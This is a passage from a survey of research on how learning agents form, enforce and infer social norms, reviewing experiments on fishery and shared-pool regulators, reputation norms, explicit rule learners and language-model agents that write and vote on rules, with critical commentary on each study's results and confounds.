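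The regulator could wait longer between changes, but it would then have fewer results to learn from. Alternatively, the designer can show the agents the current limit and train them under many different limits. The agents then learn how to act under each one and can respond to a change immediately, so the delay matters mainly early in training.

### A regulator for a shared pool

*A Centralized Norm Synthesis and Norm Enforcement Framework* (Cheang, 2023) takes this second approach, developing an idea that Cheang first published with Brandão and Sichman in 2022. The framework is meant for settings where agents cannot be assumed to be considerate and are not allowed to punish one another. For example, if one driverless car overtakes recklessly, another car can hardly retaliate without endangering its passengers.

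In the test game, five agents take turns to remove up to 1,500 units each from a common pool. After each round of five turns, a pool of size R grows by

$$\Delta R = 0.3\,R\left(1 - \frac{R}{50{,}000}\right)$$

Growth peaks at 3,750 units when the pool holds 25,000, which allows 750 units per agent per round. The pool starts with 10,000 to 30,000 units. If every agent takes the maximum, the pool empties within about six rounds.

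The norm follows a template by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, which has five parts: whom the norm covers, whether it permits, requires or forbids something, what the act is, when the norm applies, and what happens to violators. Cheang fixes three of these, so the norm always forbids all agents, at all times, to take more than a certain amount. The regulator controls the other two by setting the limit *l* and a fine multiplier λ. An agent that takes *c* units, more than the limit, pays

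$$\text{fine} = (c - l)(\lambda + 1)$$

With a limit of 300 and a multiplier of 1, an agent that takes 500 is fined 400 and keeps 100, whereas it would have kept 300 by staying within the limit. The fine comes out of the agent's reward and does not go back into the pool.

The regulator observes only the size of the pool and two measures of how regrowth compares with consumption, one over a short span and one over a longer span. It does not see what individual agents do or how they learn. It can move the limit by up to 400 units at a time and raise the multiplier to at most 3. In the formal model, its reward is the sum of the agents' rewards, which would count fines as losses. In the description of the experiment, its reward is instead proportional to total consumption, which the thesis elsewhere reports before fines. If the reward also uses consumption before fines, then fines are not subtracted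 from it.

Without a regulator, the agents took about 21,000 units per episode, little more than the average starting stock. With a regulator that acted every 100 turns, they took about 512,000, or 454,000 after fines. The agents at first learned to take almost nothing because they were paying so many fines. From around episode 500, they learned to take roughly what the limit allowed, and the regulator learned to lower the limit when the pool was small and raise it when the pool was large. The pool still collapsed in some episodes. In one, the regulator kept raising the limit, the agents exceeded it, and the pool was too depleted to recover by the time the regulator could act again.

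Cheang compared the regulator only with having no norm, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed. Perfect management of the pool could yield about 750,000 units over a full episode of 200 rounds. If agents obeyed exactly, a permanent limit of 400 would sustain the pool from any starting stock and yield 400,000 units. Two fixed limits, 400 while the pool is small and 700 once it exceeds 25,000, would yield more than 650,000. The regulator had no access to the growth formula and agents obeyed it imperfectly, but a person who knew the formula could probably have written a better rule.

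The tests also assumed that the regulator detects every violation. If it had detected only a quarter of them, it could not have deterred any agent. At the highest multiplier, an agent that took 2 units too many would face a fine of 8 units, which is the break-even point in the earlier example.

### How often and how harshly

Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, varied how often the regulator acts and how large the fines are. Each setting had five agents and ten runs. When the researchers fixed the multiplier, the regulator set only the limit. Cheang's thesis gives these averages, in thousands of units per episode:

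| Turns between changes | Fine multiplier | Consumption | Consumption after fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Set by regulator | 610 | 538 |
| 100 | Set by regulator | 512 | 454 |
| 200 | Set by regulator | 378 | 311 |
| 500 | Set by regulator | 272 | 259 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 324 | 230 |
| 100 | 1 | 415 | 370 |
| 100 | 2 | 507 | 463 |
| 100 | 3 | 531 | 524 |

Frequent changes helped, although the example of the weekly limit might suggest the reverse. Unlike in that example, these agents can see the current limit, so once trained they don't have to discover each change through fines. A regulator that acts every 500 turns makes at most two decisions per episode, so it has little chance to rescue a failing pool, and it gets only a tenth as much practice as one that acts every 50 turns. Its agents also lose learning time, because an episode with an empty pool continues until the end of the regulator's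 period. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but giving all the regulators the same number of decisions to learn from would help.

It is less clear that 50 turns is better than 100. The 50-turn figure comes from episode 4,000, around when consumption dropped by about a third. A drop of that size would lower the figure to about 410,000, below that of the 100-turn regulator. Cheang and colleagues suspect that the drop was caused by an instability common in reinforcement learning.

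Larger multipliers also helped, even though any multiplier above zero makes obedience the better choice when detection is certain. Cheang was surprised that agents learned to take amounts around the limit instead of staying below it. The fine formula may explain why. After the fine, an agent that takes *d* units too many is λ*d* worse off than if it had taken exactly the limit, while one that takes *d* too few is *d* worse off. With a multiplier of 1, the two errors are equally bad, so an agent with imprecise aim does best to aim at the limit. More generally, such an agent does best when its aim puts it over the limit in 1/(1 + λ) of its turns, which is two-thirds when the multiplier is 0.5 and a quarter when it is 3.

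This fits the total fines, which took 29% of consumption at the lowest multiplier and about 1% at the highest, so the harshest penalties collected the least. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no noticeable benefit. Cheang and colleagues warn that the pattern may not continue beyond a multiplier of 3, and very large fines might well keep agents in the early phase when they are afraid to take anything.

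### Choosing how a population judges

A regulator can also leave the punishing to the agents and decide only how they judge one another. It does this by choosing the reputation norm they use in indirect reciprocity. A simple norm of this kind has to cover four cases, depending on whether an agent helped a stranger and whether the stranger had a good or bad reputation. That allows sixteen norms. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested several of them on 500 Q-learners:

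| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent | Did cooperation emerge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Yes |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Yes |
| Image score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | No |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | No |

Under stern judging, an agent that refuses to help a free-rider keeps its good reputation, and one that helps the free-rider loses it. Under image scoring, refusing to help a free-rider earns an agent a bad reputation, so other agents then withhold help from those who enforce the norm. Under the two successful norms, stern judging and simple standing, once enough agents helped selectively, the rest of the population quickly followed. Stern judging needed fewer such agents to reach this tipping point.

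In the 2026 workshop paper *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos trained a regulator to choose among all sixteen norms. The population has 100 agents, each of which always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation. Helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 10. After the regulator picks a norm, reputations adjust to it, and at most one agent then changes strategy, usually by imitating someone who earns more. The regulator's reward is the current rate of cooperation.

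At each step, the regulator sees a sample of L interactions, sorted by whether the agent helped and whether the recipient had a good reputation, but it cannot see anyone's strategy. An agent that refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation might be a free-rider or might be enforcing the norm. There are 5,151 possible mixes of the three strategies in the population, but when L is 1 the regulator can receive only four observations. Its network has no memory, so it can only choose a response to each of the four.

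The reward can also mislead the regulator. If it picks a norm under which everyone counts as good, agents that help selectively start helping everyone, and cooperation rises at once. But free-riders now receive as much help as anyone else without helping anyone, so other agents imitate them and free-riding spreads. Pires and colleagues therefore judged each trained regulator by its long-run results. They started it from every possible mix of strategies, ran it for 2,000 steps and averaged cooperation over the last 1,000.

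The regulator generally did better when it saw more interactions, though not every increase helped. With 1,000 observations, it could guide the population to cooperation from many more starting points than with one. It still failed when nearly everyone either always helped or never helped. These agents ignore reputation, so those who never help earn more than those who always help, whatever the norm.

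With one observation, however, the learned regulator did about as well as one that chose norms at random. Even with many observations, it did worse than a good fixed norm such as stern judging. Pires and colleagues present these as early results, and training was part of the problem. The population often got stuck with almost nobody helping, so the regulator trained mostly on that situation and lost its ability to handle others. Running several populations in parallel reduced this problem.

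Image scoring produced moderately high cooperation in this population, but none among Chiva Gil's Q-learners. The experiments differ in several ways, including how agents learn, so they don't show what caused the difference. But they suggest that a regulator trained on one kind of agent may choose the wrong norm for another.

### Steering without a rule of conduct

A designer can steer a group without forbidding anything, by replacing the reward that agents learn from. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Multi-Agent Reward Prediction. The method starts with judgments of whole episodes, because goals such as equality or sustainability apply to a group's behavior over time, not to any single action.

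The researchers tested it in the Harvest game, where apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. After each episode, a formula scores the group on a chosen measure, such as total harvest or equality. A neural network shared by all the agents then learns to assign a reward r̂ to each observation and action, so that better episodes have larger totals. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the predicted totals for two episodes, the network estimates the probability that x is the better one as

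$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}$$

For example, totals of 12 and 10 give a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the actual rankings. Meanwhile, each agent learns its task policy from r̂ instead of the game's reward for apples.

Agents rewarded for eating apples and trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, stripped the orchard and never recovered. Agents trained on the learned reward came to harvest sustainably. One of the two versions tested, which compares the combined records of all the agents, learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others, though nobody had programmed that distinction. The other version, which compares individual agents' records, did not clearly learn the distinction, but its agents did about as well.

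When Caftory and colleagues optimised total harvest alone, equality declined in one version. Optimising harvest multiplied by equality fixed this without reducing the harvest. The evidence comes from only one game. The comparison with PPO also makes the method look somewhat better than it should, because an older algorithm trained with the unmodified apple reward eventually learned restraint. The method requires control over every agent's reward, so it wouldn't suit competing car companies.

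Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, change how agents share what they produce without changing the agents' motives. Fifty agents form a network, and each has a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to the pools, the contributions grow, and a learned planner divides the result. The agents then tend to copy neighbours who are doing better.

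Two obvious ways of dividing the pools failed. Equal shares rewarded free-riders as much as contributors, and cooperation fell to almost nothing. Shares proportional to contributions kept about half the population cooperating, but an agent that became too poor to contribute received nothing and could never recover. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, rose to about 0.65.

The planner, a neural network rewarded only for the population's average resources, brought cooperation close to 100% and kept the Gini coefficient near 0.3 on one type of network. None of eight training runs succeeded without teachers, and none succeeded when the planner could imitate only the two simple rules. Seven of eight succeeded when it could also imitate a ready-made rule that blends the two according to the state of the pool.

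Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner with a readable formula that mixes proportional shares, equal shares and a portion for the pool's owner, with weights that depend on how rich the pool's members are. Suppose a pool of 100 units has five members, and only the owner and one other member contributed, in equal amounts. In the poorest groups, the formula gives the owner about 40, the other contributor 36 and each non-contributor 8. In slightly richer groups, non-contributors get less than 1 each. The formula therefore supports the very poor but stops supporting free-riders once the group has enough to contribute.

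A second version of the formula also depends on how many neighbours the pool's owner has. On newly generated networks, in runs a hundred times longer than the training episodes, it sustained cooperation on all four types of network, while the neural planner's performance deteriorated on two. The formula averages the planner's decisions over broad groups of similar situations, which may have removed quirks that worked only on the training networks. People can also read and debate the formula before anyone uses it.

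### Whether the agents have a norm

One could object that all this is incentive design, since the regulator sets incentives and the agents respond to them without holding any norm. Cheang partly concedes this, noting that neither the agents nor the regulator has any contextual knowledge about norms and that both learn only from past states and rewards.

The best reply is that a norm can exist in a public rule and its enforcement, whatever goes on inside the agents. Cheang's limit is visible to everyone and classifies taking more as forbidden, and agents that break it are sanctioned. But by Hadfield and Weingast's standard, the fine may only be a fee, because agents that hover around the limit probably break it about as often as they keep it. The case for calling the limit a norm is stronger at the higher multipliers, where agents keep to it more consistently.

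Even then, the arrangement resembles law more than a social norm, because only the regulator reacts to violations and the other agents have no reason to care about them. If the fines stopped, the agents would learn to take more and would have no motive to restore the limit. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues, by contrast, have their own motive to keep punishing what the group disapproves of.

The objection is weaker against reputation norms. The regulator decides what counts as good conduct, but the agents enforce it by refusing to help those with bad reputations. They do so out of self-interest, which Chiva Gil considers an advantage because the system then doesn't need control over their rewards.

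Caftory and colleagues' agents are the opposite of Cheang's. They have a motive to leave the last apple, but there is no rule against taking it, and no one reacts if an agent takes it. They are closer to Hughes and colleagues' inequality-averse agents, which behave well because of a built-in preference.

### Who sets the objective

A regulator can learn which rule works only after someone has defined success. In these experiments, the researchers chose the measure, not the agents. Cheang's regulator maximises a total, so an equal split among five agents scores the same as one agent taking everything. Oin and colleagues' planner maximises an average, and they note that this does not guarantee low inequality, although inequality turned out to be low.

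If equality is added to the objective, someone must decide how much weight to give it, because training can't settle that question. Suppose one policy produces a harvest of 100 with an equality score of 0.5, and another produces 70 with a score of 0.9. A regulator that maximises the harvest picks the first policy. A regulator that maximises the product of the two measures, as Caftory and colleagues' did, picks the second, which scores 63 against 50 for the first.

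Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed measure may be inadequate where people disagree about goals or change their minds, and warn that people could use such methods to manipulate populations. They argue that social media platforms already regulate collective behaviour by maximising engagement, and that people could at least inspect an explicit objective such as fairness. But that helps only if the people affected can find out what the objective is and can change it.

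Whose rewards a regulator counts matters as much as the formula. One of Cheang's examples of a collective action problem is a market in which each firm increases its supply, which lowers the price for all of them. Cheang notes that this is bad for the firms but not necessarily for society. A regulator that maximised the firms' combined reward would learn to restrict supply and keep prices high, so customers would pay more, as they would under a cartel.

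## Agents that write explicit rules and learn their value

Cheang's regulator could change two numbers in a rule, but Cheang had fixed the rest of the wording. Agents can also write whole rules for themselves. An explicit norm is a stored rule with a condition and an act that the rule requires or forbids when the condition holds. Here is one for an agent that decides whether its owner's phone should ring:

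> IF the call is urgent AND the caller is a friend THEN ring

In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) treat such a rule as a commitment, which also records who owes the act to whom. Here, the person being called owes it to the caller.

The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues store their norm in network weights, so the researchers had to infer what each group disapproved of from patterns of zapping. Anyone can read an explicit norm directly. An agent can send it to another agent, cite it to explain a decision, or revise it by adding or deleting a condition. However, agents can only write rules about the features they are given. The phone agents know only where the owner is (five places), how the caller is related to the owner (four possibilities) and whether the call is urgent, so they can't write a rule about the time of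 day. A rule can leave any of the three features open, so there are 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 possible conditions and, with two acts, 180 possible rules.

### From a random guess to a shared rule

Agrawal and colleagues adapt XCS, a rule-learning algorithm. A genetic algorithm proposes new rules by recombining and altering old ones, and reinforcement learning estimates each rule's value. For each rule, the agent stores the predicted reward, the usual error of that prediction, a fitness score and the number of copies of the rule.

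Suppose an agent with no rules receives an urgent call from a friend while its owner is at home.

1. No stored rule matches, so the agent invents some. It picks a random part of the situation as the condition and a random act. One result is the rule above.
2. The agent compares ringing with silence by combining the predictions of all matching rules, giving fitter rules more weight. Now and then it acts at random instead.
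3. The phone rings. The owner and the caller each gain 1 point and a neighbour gains 0.67, so an agent that weighs everyone equally receives 2.67.
4. The agent updates the rules that recommended ringing. It leaves the others alone, because it can't know what silence would have earned.

Each prediction moves towards the reward just received, as in Q-learning. With a learning rate of 0.2, a prediction that starts at 0 rises to 0.53 after the first call and to 0.96 after a second identical call.

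Fitness depends on how accurate a rule's predictions are, so a rule that reliably predicts a bad outcome can be very fit. If the error ε is below a threshold ε₀, the rule's accuracy is 1. Otherwise it is

$$\kappa = \alpha\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0}\right)^{-v}$$

For example, with α at 0.1 and v at 5, a rule whose error is twice the threshold has an accuracy of only 0.003. The rule's fitness then moves towards its share of the total accuracy of all the rules that recommended the same act.

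Once these rules have had enough use, the agent draws 30% of them at random and breeds new rules from the two fittest. Crossover mixes the parents' conditions, and mutation adds or removes a condition. Removing "the caller is a friend" from the example leaves "IF the call is urgent THEN ring", which applies to far more calls. If the broader rule also predicts reward more accurately, the agent can replace the narrower rule with another copy of the broader one. It still rings for urgent calls from friends, because the broader rule covers them. A rule that predicts badly is more likely to be deleted without such a replacement, because the agent favors unfit rules for deletion when its store is full.

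In one of the experimental societies, 97.4% of the agents came to follow the broader rule, well above the usual 90% threshold.

### Explaining a violation

Norms can conflict. An agent that rings for an urgent call during a meeting follows one rule and breaks another, and a neighbour who knows only that phones should be silent in meetings will sanction it. Some agents can explain a choice by sending the rules behind it. The neighbour's agent then weighs the rules it also follows against the broken one to work out whether it would have rung too. If so, it does not sanction. If it rejects the explanation, the sanction lowers the reward predictions of the cited rules, so explanations also influence which rules survive and reproduce.

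Agrawal and colleagues compared these agents with learners that couldn't explain their actions and with agents that followed a fixed list of rules. Pragmatic agents weigh everyone's payoff equally, selfish ones count only their own, and considerate ones count only other people's. Social experience is the weighted sum of payoffs, and cohesion is the share of actions that the people affected regard as compliant. Each result comes from eight runs of 10,000 steps.

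| Society | Agents | Social experience | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Fixed rules | 0.68 | 27% |
| Pragmatic | Learning, no explanations | 1.21 | 56% |
| Pragmatic | Learning, with explanations | 1.94 | 89% |
| Selfish | Fixed rules | 0.68 | 27% |
| Selfish | Learning, no explanations | 1.10 | 49% |
| Selfish | Learning, with explanations | 1.55 | 68% |
| Considerate | Fixed rules | 0.69 | 27% |
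| Considerate | Learning, no explanations | 0.97 | 70% |
| Considerate | Learning, with explanations | 1.93 | 77% |

The fixed agents are a weak baseline because they choose at random whenever their rules conflict. Comparing the two kinds of learner is more useful. Pragmatic agents without explanations learned cautious rules, such as ringing for urgent calls, for people the owner knows, or in an emergency room. Surprisingly, pragmatic agents with explanations settled on the single rule of always ringing, even for casual calls in a library.

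The payoffs show why. Suppose a friend calls a library user for a chat. If the phone rings without an explanation, the user and the caller gain 0.5 each and a neighbour loses 1, for a total of 0. If the phone stays silent, the total is 0.5. But if the neighbour accepts an explanation for the ringing, the simulation changes the neighbour's payoff from −1 to +1, which raises the total for ringing to 2 even though the phone is just as loud.

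Much of the improvement may therefore come from the assumption that people enjoy a disturbance once they agree with the reason for it. Results from the selfish societies support this, because the same two rules (ring for urgent calls, ignore casual calls from strangers) emerged with and without explanations, yet explanations raised social experience from 1.10 to 1.55. A stricter experiment would let explanations cancel the sanction but not the neighbour's annoyance.

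Explanations can also reveal private information, such as who is calling. Agrawal and colleagues leave the balance between privacy and detail to future work. A follow-up, *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), uses the same kind of rule learner to produce reasons, which observers consider before deciding how to react.

### Warnings as well as penalties

Observers can also tell an offender what it has done wrong. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) compared penalties with two milder reactions. A "tell" is an explicit message that names the offence and the likely penalty. A "hint" is an implicit sign of approval or disapproval, such as coldness towards someone sniffling in a café. Their framework, Nest, uses hints alongside penalties.

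The simulation has 100 agents in a pandemic, 30 of them infected at the start. They move between home, a park, a café and a clinic, and learn by Q-learning. The designers supply one norm as an explicit rule, which forbids infected agents that look ill from being in the three public places. Healthy agents may force an offender into quarantine, and the offender then loses 1 point. An agent that receives a tell or a hint gives itself a pseudoreward for the penalty it might face later, weighted at 50% of a real penalty for a tell and 30% for a hint. It can therefore learn to stay at home before anyone has quarantined it. Bystanders can also learn from what they witness.

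Tzeng and colleagues set the total rate of reactions at 38% in every society that had any, to keep the amount of information equal. In the penalty society, all reactions were penalties. In the others, the rate was 20% for penalties and 18% for tells, hints or plain expressions of emotion.

| Society | Infected agents staying home | Agents that died | Agents vaccinated | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
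| No reactions | 61% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 0.19 |
| Penalties only | 96% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 0.26 |
| Penalties and tells | 95% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 0.26 |
| Penalties and emotions | 95% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 0.23 |
| Penalties and hints (Nest) | 99% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 0.31 |

Self-isolation passed 90% in every society except the one without reactions. It reached that level sooner with hints or emotions than with penalties alone or with tells.

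The much larger difference in deaths is associated with vaccination, which no rule required. Vaccination may have differed partly because the clinic is one of the forbidden places. Others mistake a healthy agent for a sick one a fifth of the time, so agents may have learned to stay away from the clinic to avoid quarantine. This would explain why vaccination was lower with penalties than with no reactions, but not why hints raised it again.

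The comparison between hints and tells is also confounded. A hint makes an agent feel guilt or pleasure immediately and anticipate a penalty, while a tell only makes it anticipate the penalty. Hints may have worked better because of the added emotion, which the experiment could have checked by using tells that also made agents feel guilty. The agents also share the parameters of a single policy, so those in the same situation tend to act alike. This makes 90% agreement much easier to reach than among separate learners.

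### Norms for whoever is worst off

A rule such as "always ring" can do well on total payoff while leaving one person worse off. For example, a phone owner who has to take a casual call from a stranger loses 1.5 points. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) make this objection to methods that add up everyone's payoffs in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*. Their method, RAWL·E, uses the maximin principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which favours making the worst-off member of a group as well off as possible.

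Four agents gather berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. In the capabilities harvest, tall agents can find only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the allotment harvest, each agent must stay within its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. An agent's well-being is the number of days it has left to live, given its health and the berries it carries.

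After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after, and gives itself a pseudoreward:

$$F = \begin{cases} +0.4 & \text{if the lowest well-being rose} \\ 0 & \text{if it stayed the same} \\ -0.4 & \text{if it fell} \end{cases}$$

In the stricter version given in the description of the experiments, an agent also loses 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did something else. In both versions, the agent adds F to its ordinary reward and trains a neural network on the sum.

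An ordinary agent gets 1 point for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one, so it does better by eating. A RAWL·E agent gets only 0.8 for eating, but 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for a throw that helps the worst-off agent. The designers lowered its reward for eating so that it wouldn't get more reward overall, but this also makes throwing more attractive by comparison. A baseline that also got 0.8 for eating would show how much of the generosity is due to maximin.

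A separate module records each agent's behaviour as explicit rules, for example:

> IF own health is high AND carrying a medium number of berries AND a neighbour's well-being is low THEN throw

Each rule has a fitness

$$\tau = \text{num} \cdot r' \cdot \lambda^{\eta}$$

where num is how often the agent has used the rule, r′ is its reward including F, and λ^η makes the score decay with the rule's age η. The module regularly deletes the least fit rules. When 90% of the agents share a rule, it enters a common list of norms, which with four agents requires all of them. The list only describes what the agents do, however. The neural network chooses every action, so deleting a norm from the list would change nobody's behaviour, whereas the phone agents actually decide by their rules.

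Woodgate and colleagues tested both scenarios for 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps:

| Average per episode | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotments, baseline | Allotments, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
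| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

In both scenarios, well-being became more equal and the worst-off agent gained substantially, while total well-being did not fall. RAWL·E agents used norms of throwing berries much more often. But neither the total number of berries eaten nor the smallest number eaten by any one agent rose significantly, so the poorest agents had more in reserve without clearly eating more. The published settings also need checking, because an agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step could not starve within 50 steps, yet whole groups died out before then.

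### When helping one agent costs the rest

An agent that throws a berry loses only that berry, so the harvest games never require a large sacrifice. Suppose instead that four agents have well-being of 5, 20, 20 and 20. One action would change this to 6, 10, 10 and 10, and another to 5, 30, 30 and 30. An agent following maximin would choose the first, although it reduces the total from 65 to 36 and the second would raise it to 95.

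A defender of maximin can reply that the other three are still better off than the first agent after their loss. This is persuasive if the extra unit keeps the first agent alive, but much less so if it makes little difference. RAWL·E gives the same 0.4 in both cases, because it gives that amount for any improvement in the minimum, however small. The fixed amount limits what an agent will give up itself, but not what it will take from others, whose losses don't count unless one of them becomes the new worst-off. Rawls meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society, and applying it to every action is much more demanding.

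Agents that aim at maximin may not achieve it. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025), agents played a similar game under different principles. With maximin, the poorest agent ended up with 2.09 berries on average, compared with 2.06 in a society of egoists, 2.81 when agents averaged several principles, and 3.23 when they aimed at equality. Maximin did produce the highest total, 79.5 berries, compared with 77.1 for utilitarian agents, whose goal was the total. These results are preliminary and come from one game. A plausible explanation is that the maximin signal changes only when the poorest agent's position changes, so agents often get no feedback from it, whereas a measure of equality responds to every agent.

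### Feeding extracted rules back into decisions

RAWL·E records the norms in its agents' behaviour but does not use them. *Norm Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents With Synthesized Normative Rules* (Abdul Kadir, Selamat and Krejcar, 2024) describes a framework that extracts rules from what a reinforcement learner has already learned and gives each rule a salience, or strength. The framework then uses the rules to adjust the learner's Q-values, the estimates from which it chooses its actions. Extracting rules from learned behaviour is meant to reduce the work of designers, who in IRON, an older rule-generating method, must specify which situations count as conflicts.

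The feedback improved performance only when the researchers extracted the rules offline, edited them and used absolute salience values. Abdul Kadir and colleagues identify unstable salience as the limitation. Feedback during learning could reinforce chance differences between estimates. Suppose an agent values turning left at 0.50 and turning right at 0.48 purely by chance. If the framework extracts "turn left" as a rule and adds 0.10 to its estimated value, the agent will try turning right less often and may never discover its mistake.

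A rule extracted from an agent's own Q-values also gives that agent no new information. The people who edited the rules may have added the extra information, and if so, they deserve some of the credit. Extracted rules might be more useful to a new agent that has not yet learned anything, or to a person checking what the original agent has learned.

### Norms written by language models

Every system described so far in this section adjusts numbers in response to reward. The phone agents update the predictions stored with their rules, Nest and the framework of Abdul Kadir and colleagues update Q-values, and RAWL·E updates the weights of a neural network. The language-model agents in the studies below keep their weights fixed and adapt by taking saved text, such as a memory of past events or the wording of a norm, into account in their next decision.

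In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) put ten agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simulated town for two days. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", who began with norms and tried to persuade others to adopt them. An agent stores each norm as a sentence, such as "no smoking indoors", with an importance score from 1 to 100 and a label for whether it describes what people do or what they ought to do. Norms spread when agents talk or observe one another. Before adopting a norm, an agent checks that the norm matches the conversation it came from, has the right label, and doesn't repeat or contradict a norm the agent already holds. The agent then takes its norms into account when it plans its day.

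In all five runs, every agent came to accept and follow the norms against smoking indoors and making noise in public. One habitual smoker lit up again 12 minutes after apologising to a neighbour. A second agent then told him that smoking was forbidden in the café, and the next day the smoker reminded someone else of the rule.

This was an easy test, since all three entrepreneurs supported both norms and nobody campaigned against them. The smokers also started with a preference rather than a norm, so they had no opposing norm for the contradiction check to protect. Tipping was a harder test because the agents were evenly divided, with two entrepreneurs in favour and one against. It became the norm every time, but this took until the end of the second day. Ren and colleagues attribute its success to the entrepreneurs, but a preference for tipping in the models' training data could have had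 the same effect. Giving the opponents the extra entrepreneur would help to separate the two explanations.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents make rules for a shared fishery. In each round, every agent proposes a policy in plain language and votes on the proposals, and all of them see the winning text before they next fish. Agents can also punish one another. In the listed settings, punishing doesn't reduce the punisher's own payoff, which removes the second-order free-rider problem. The agents aren't given the formula linking their effort to their payoff, so they have to infer it from what they and others earn.

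In one example with plentiful fish, agents based on DeepSeek-R1 began with a policy of maximum effort and had cut it to 60% by round 10. Agents based on GPT-4o took until about round 30 to reach the same level. When the researchers removed parts of the design, groups that could vote but not learn from successful neighbours lasted an average of 27.1 rounds out of a possible 50. Groups that could learn from neighbours but not vote lasted 17.6, and groups that could do neither lasted 16.2. An explicit common rule apparently helped more than imitation, perhaps because the most successful agent in the short run is often the one that overfishes.

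It is hard to say where such norms come from. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that a language model told it is playing a public goods game will probably recognise the game from its training data. These experiments show that models can sustain norms, but not what the models treat as being at stake. Gupta and colleagues hide the payoff formula partly for this reason, but their prompts still tell a familiar story about villagers who share a lake.

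Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the rules binding. Five agents write laws for a fishery as short Python programs, test them in a sandbox and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of groups survived without starvation with lawmaking and 52.5% without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Lawmaking also brought no significant benefit in the harshest version, where each agent needs 7 units per round and the lake eventually yields at most 28, enough for only four of them.

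The agents often proposed expelling a member but almost always voted against it. Maximin would not help them decide, because the worst-off agent is left with nothing whether they expel one agent or all five starve.

Their votes also depended on how the law was presented. In a controlled test, the same expulsion law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full code did not eliminate the difference, even though most of them understood the law well enough to describe the removal in their own words.

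## Inferring the rules of a community one joins

The fishery agents wrote their own laws and could read them before voting. A newcomer to an established community usually has to infer rules that others made, while also doing its own work. A population that is still forming a norm can settle on any of several answers, as the berry planters did, but a newcomer can be wrong about the norm its community has already settled on. It also has evidence that the founders of a norm lack: what members do, what they punish, and what it hears from whoever claims to speak for them.

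### Learning from what others pass up

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a newcomer agent that learns a community's norms by watching its members. If a member walks past an apple that it would gain by eating, something other than its own reward is probably stopping it, and that could be a norm.

Their formal setting, a norm-augmented Markov game, adds three things to an ordinary Markov game. A norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it has complied. Each agent has a prior, which is its initial probability that everyone follows a given norm nearly all the time. Each agent also has a violation cost C, a pseudoreward that makes it averse to breaking norms it believes in. Its reward becomes

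$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

where $P_i(\nu)$ is its current belief in the norm and h is its history. If an apple is worth 1 point, the violation cost is 1 and the agent is 30% sure that the apple is off limits, taking it is worth 0.7.

The test world combines private land with the polluted river of Clean Up. As in the Harvest game, apples grow back faster near other apples. Coloured areas mark each agent's territory, though nothing physically keeps others out. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

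Norms in this world are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition forbids an action that would have a specified result, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple on someone else's land. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 candidate norms by combining such conditions with different numerical thresholds.

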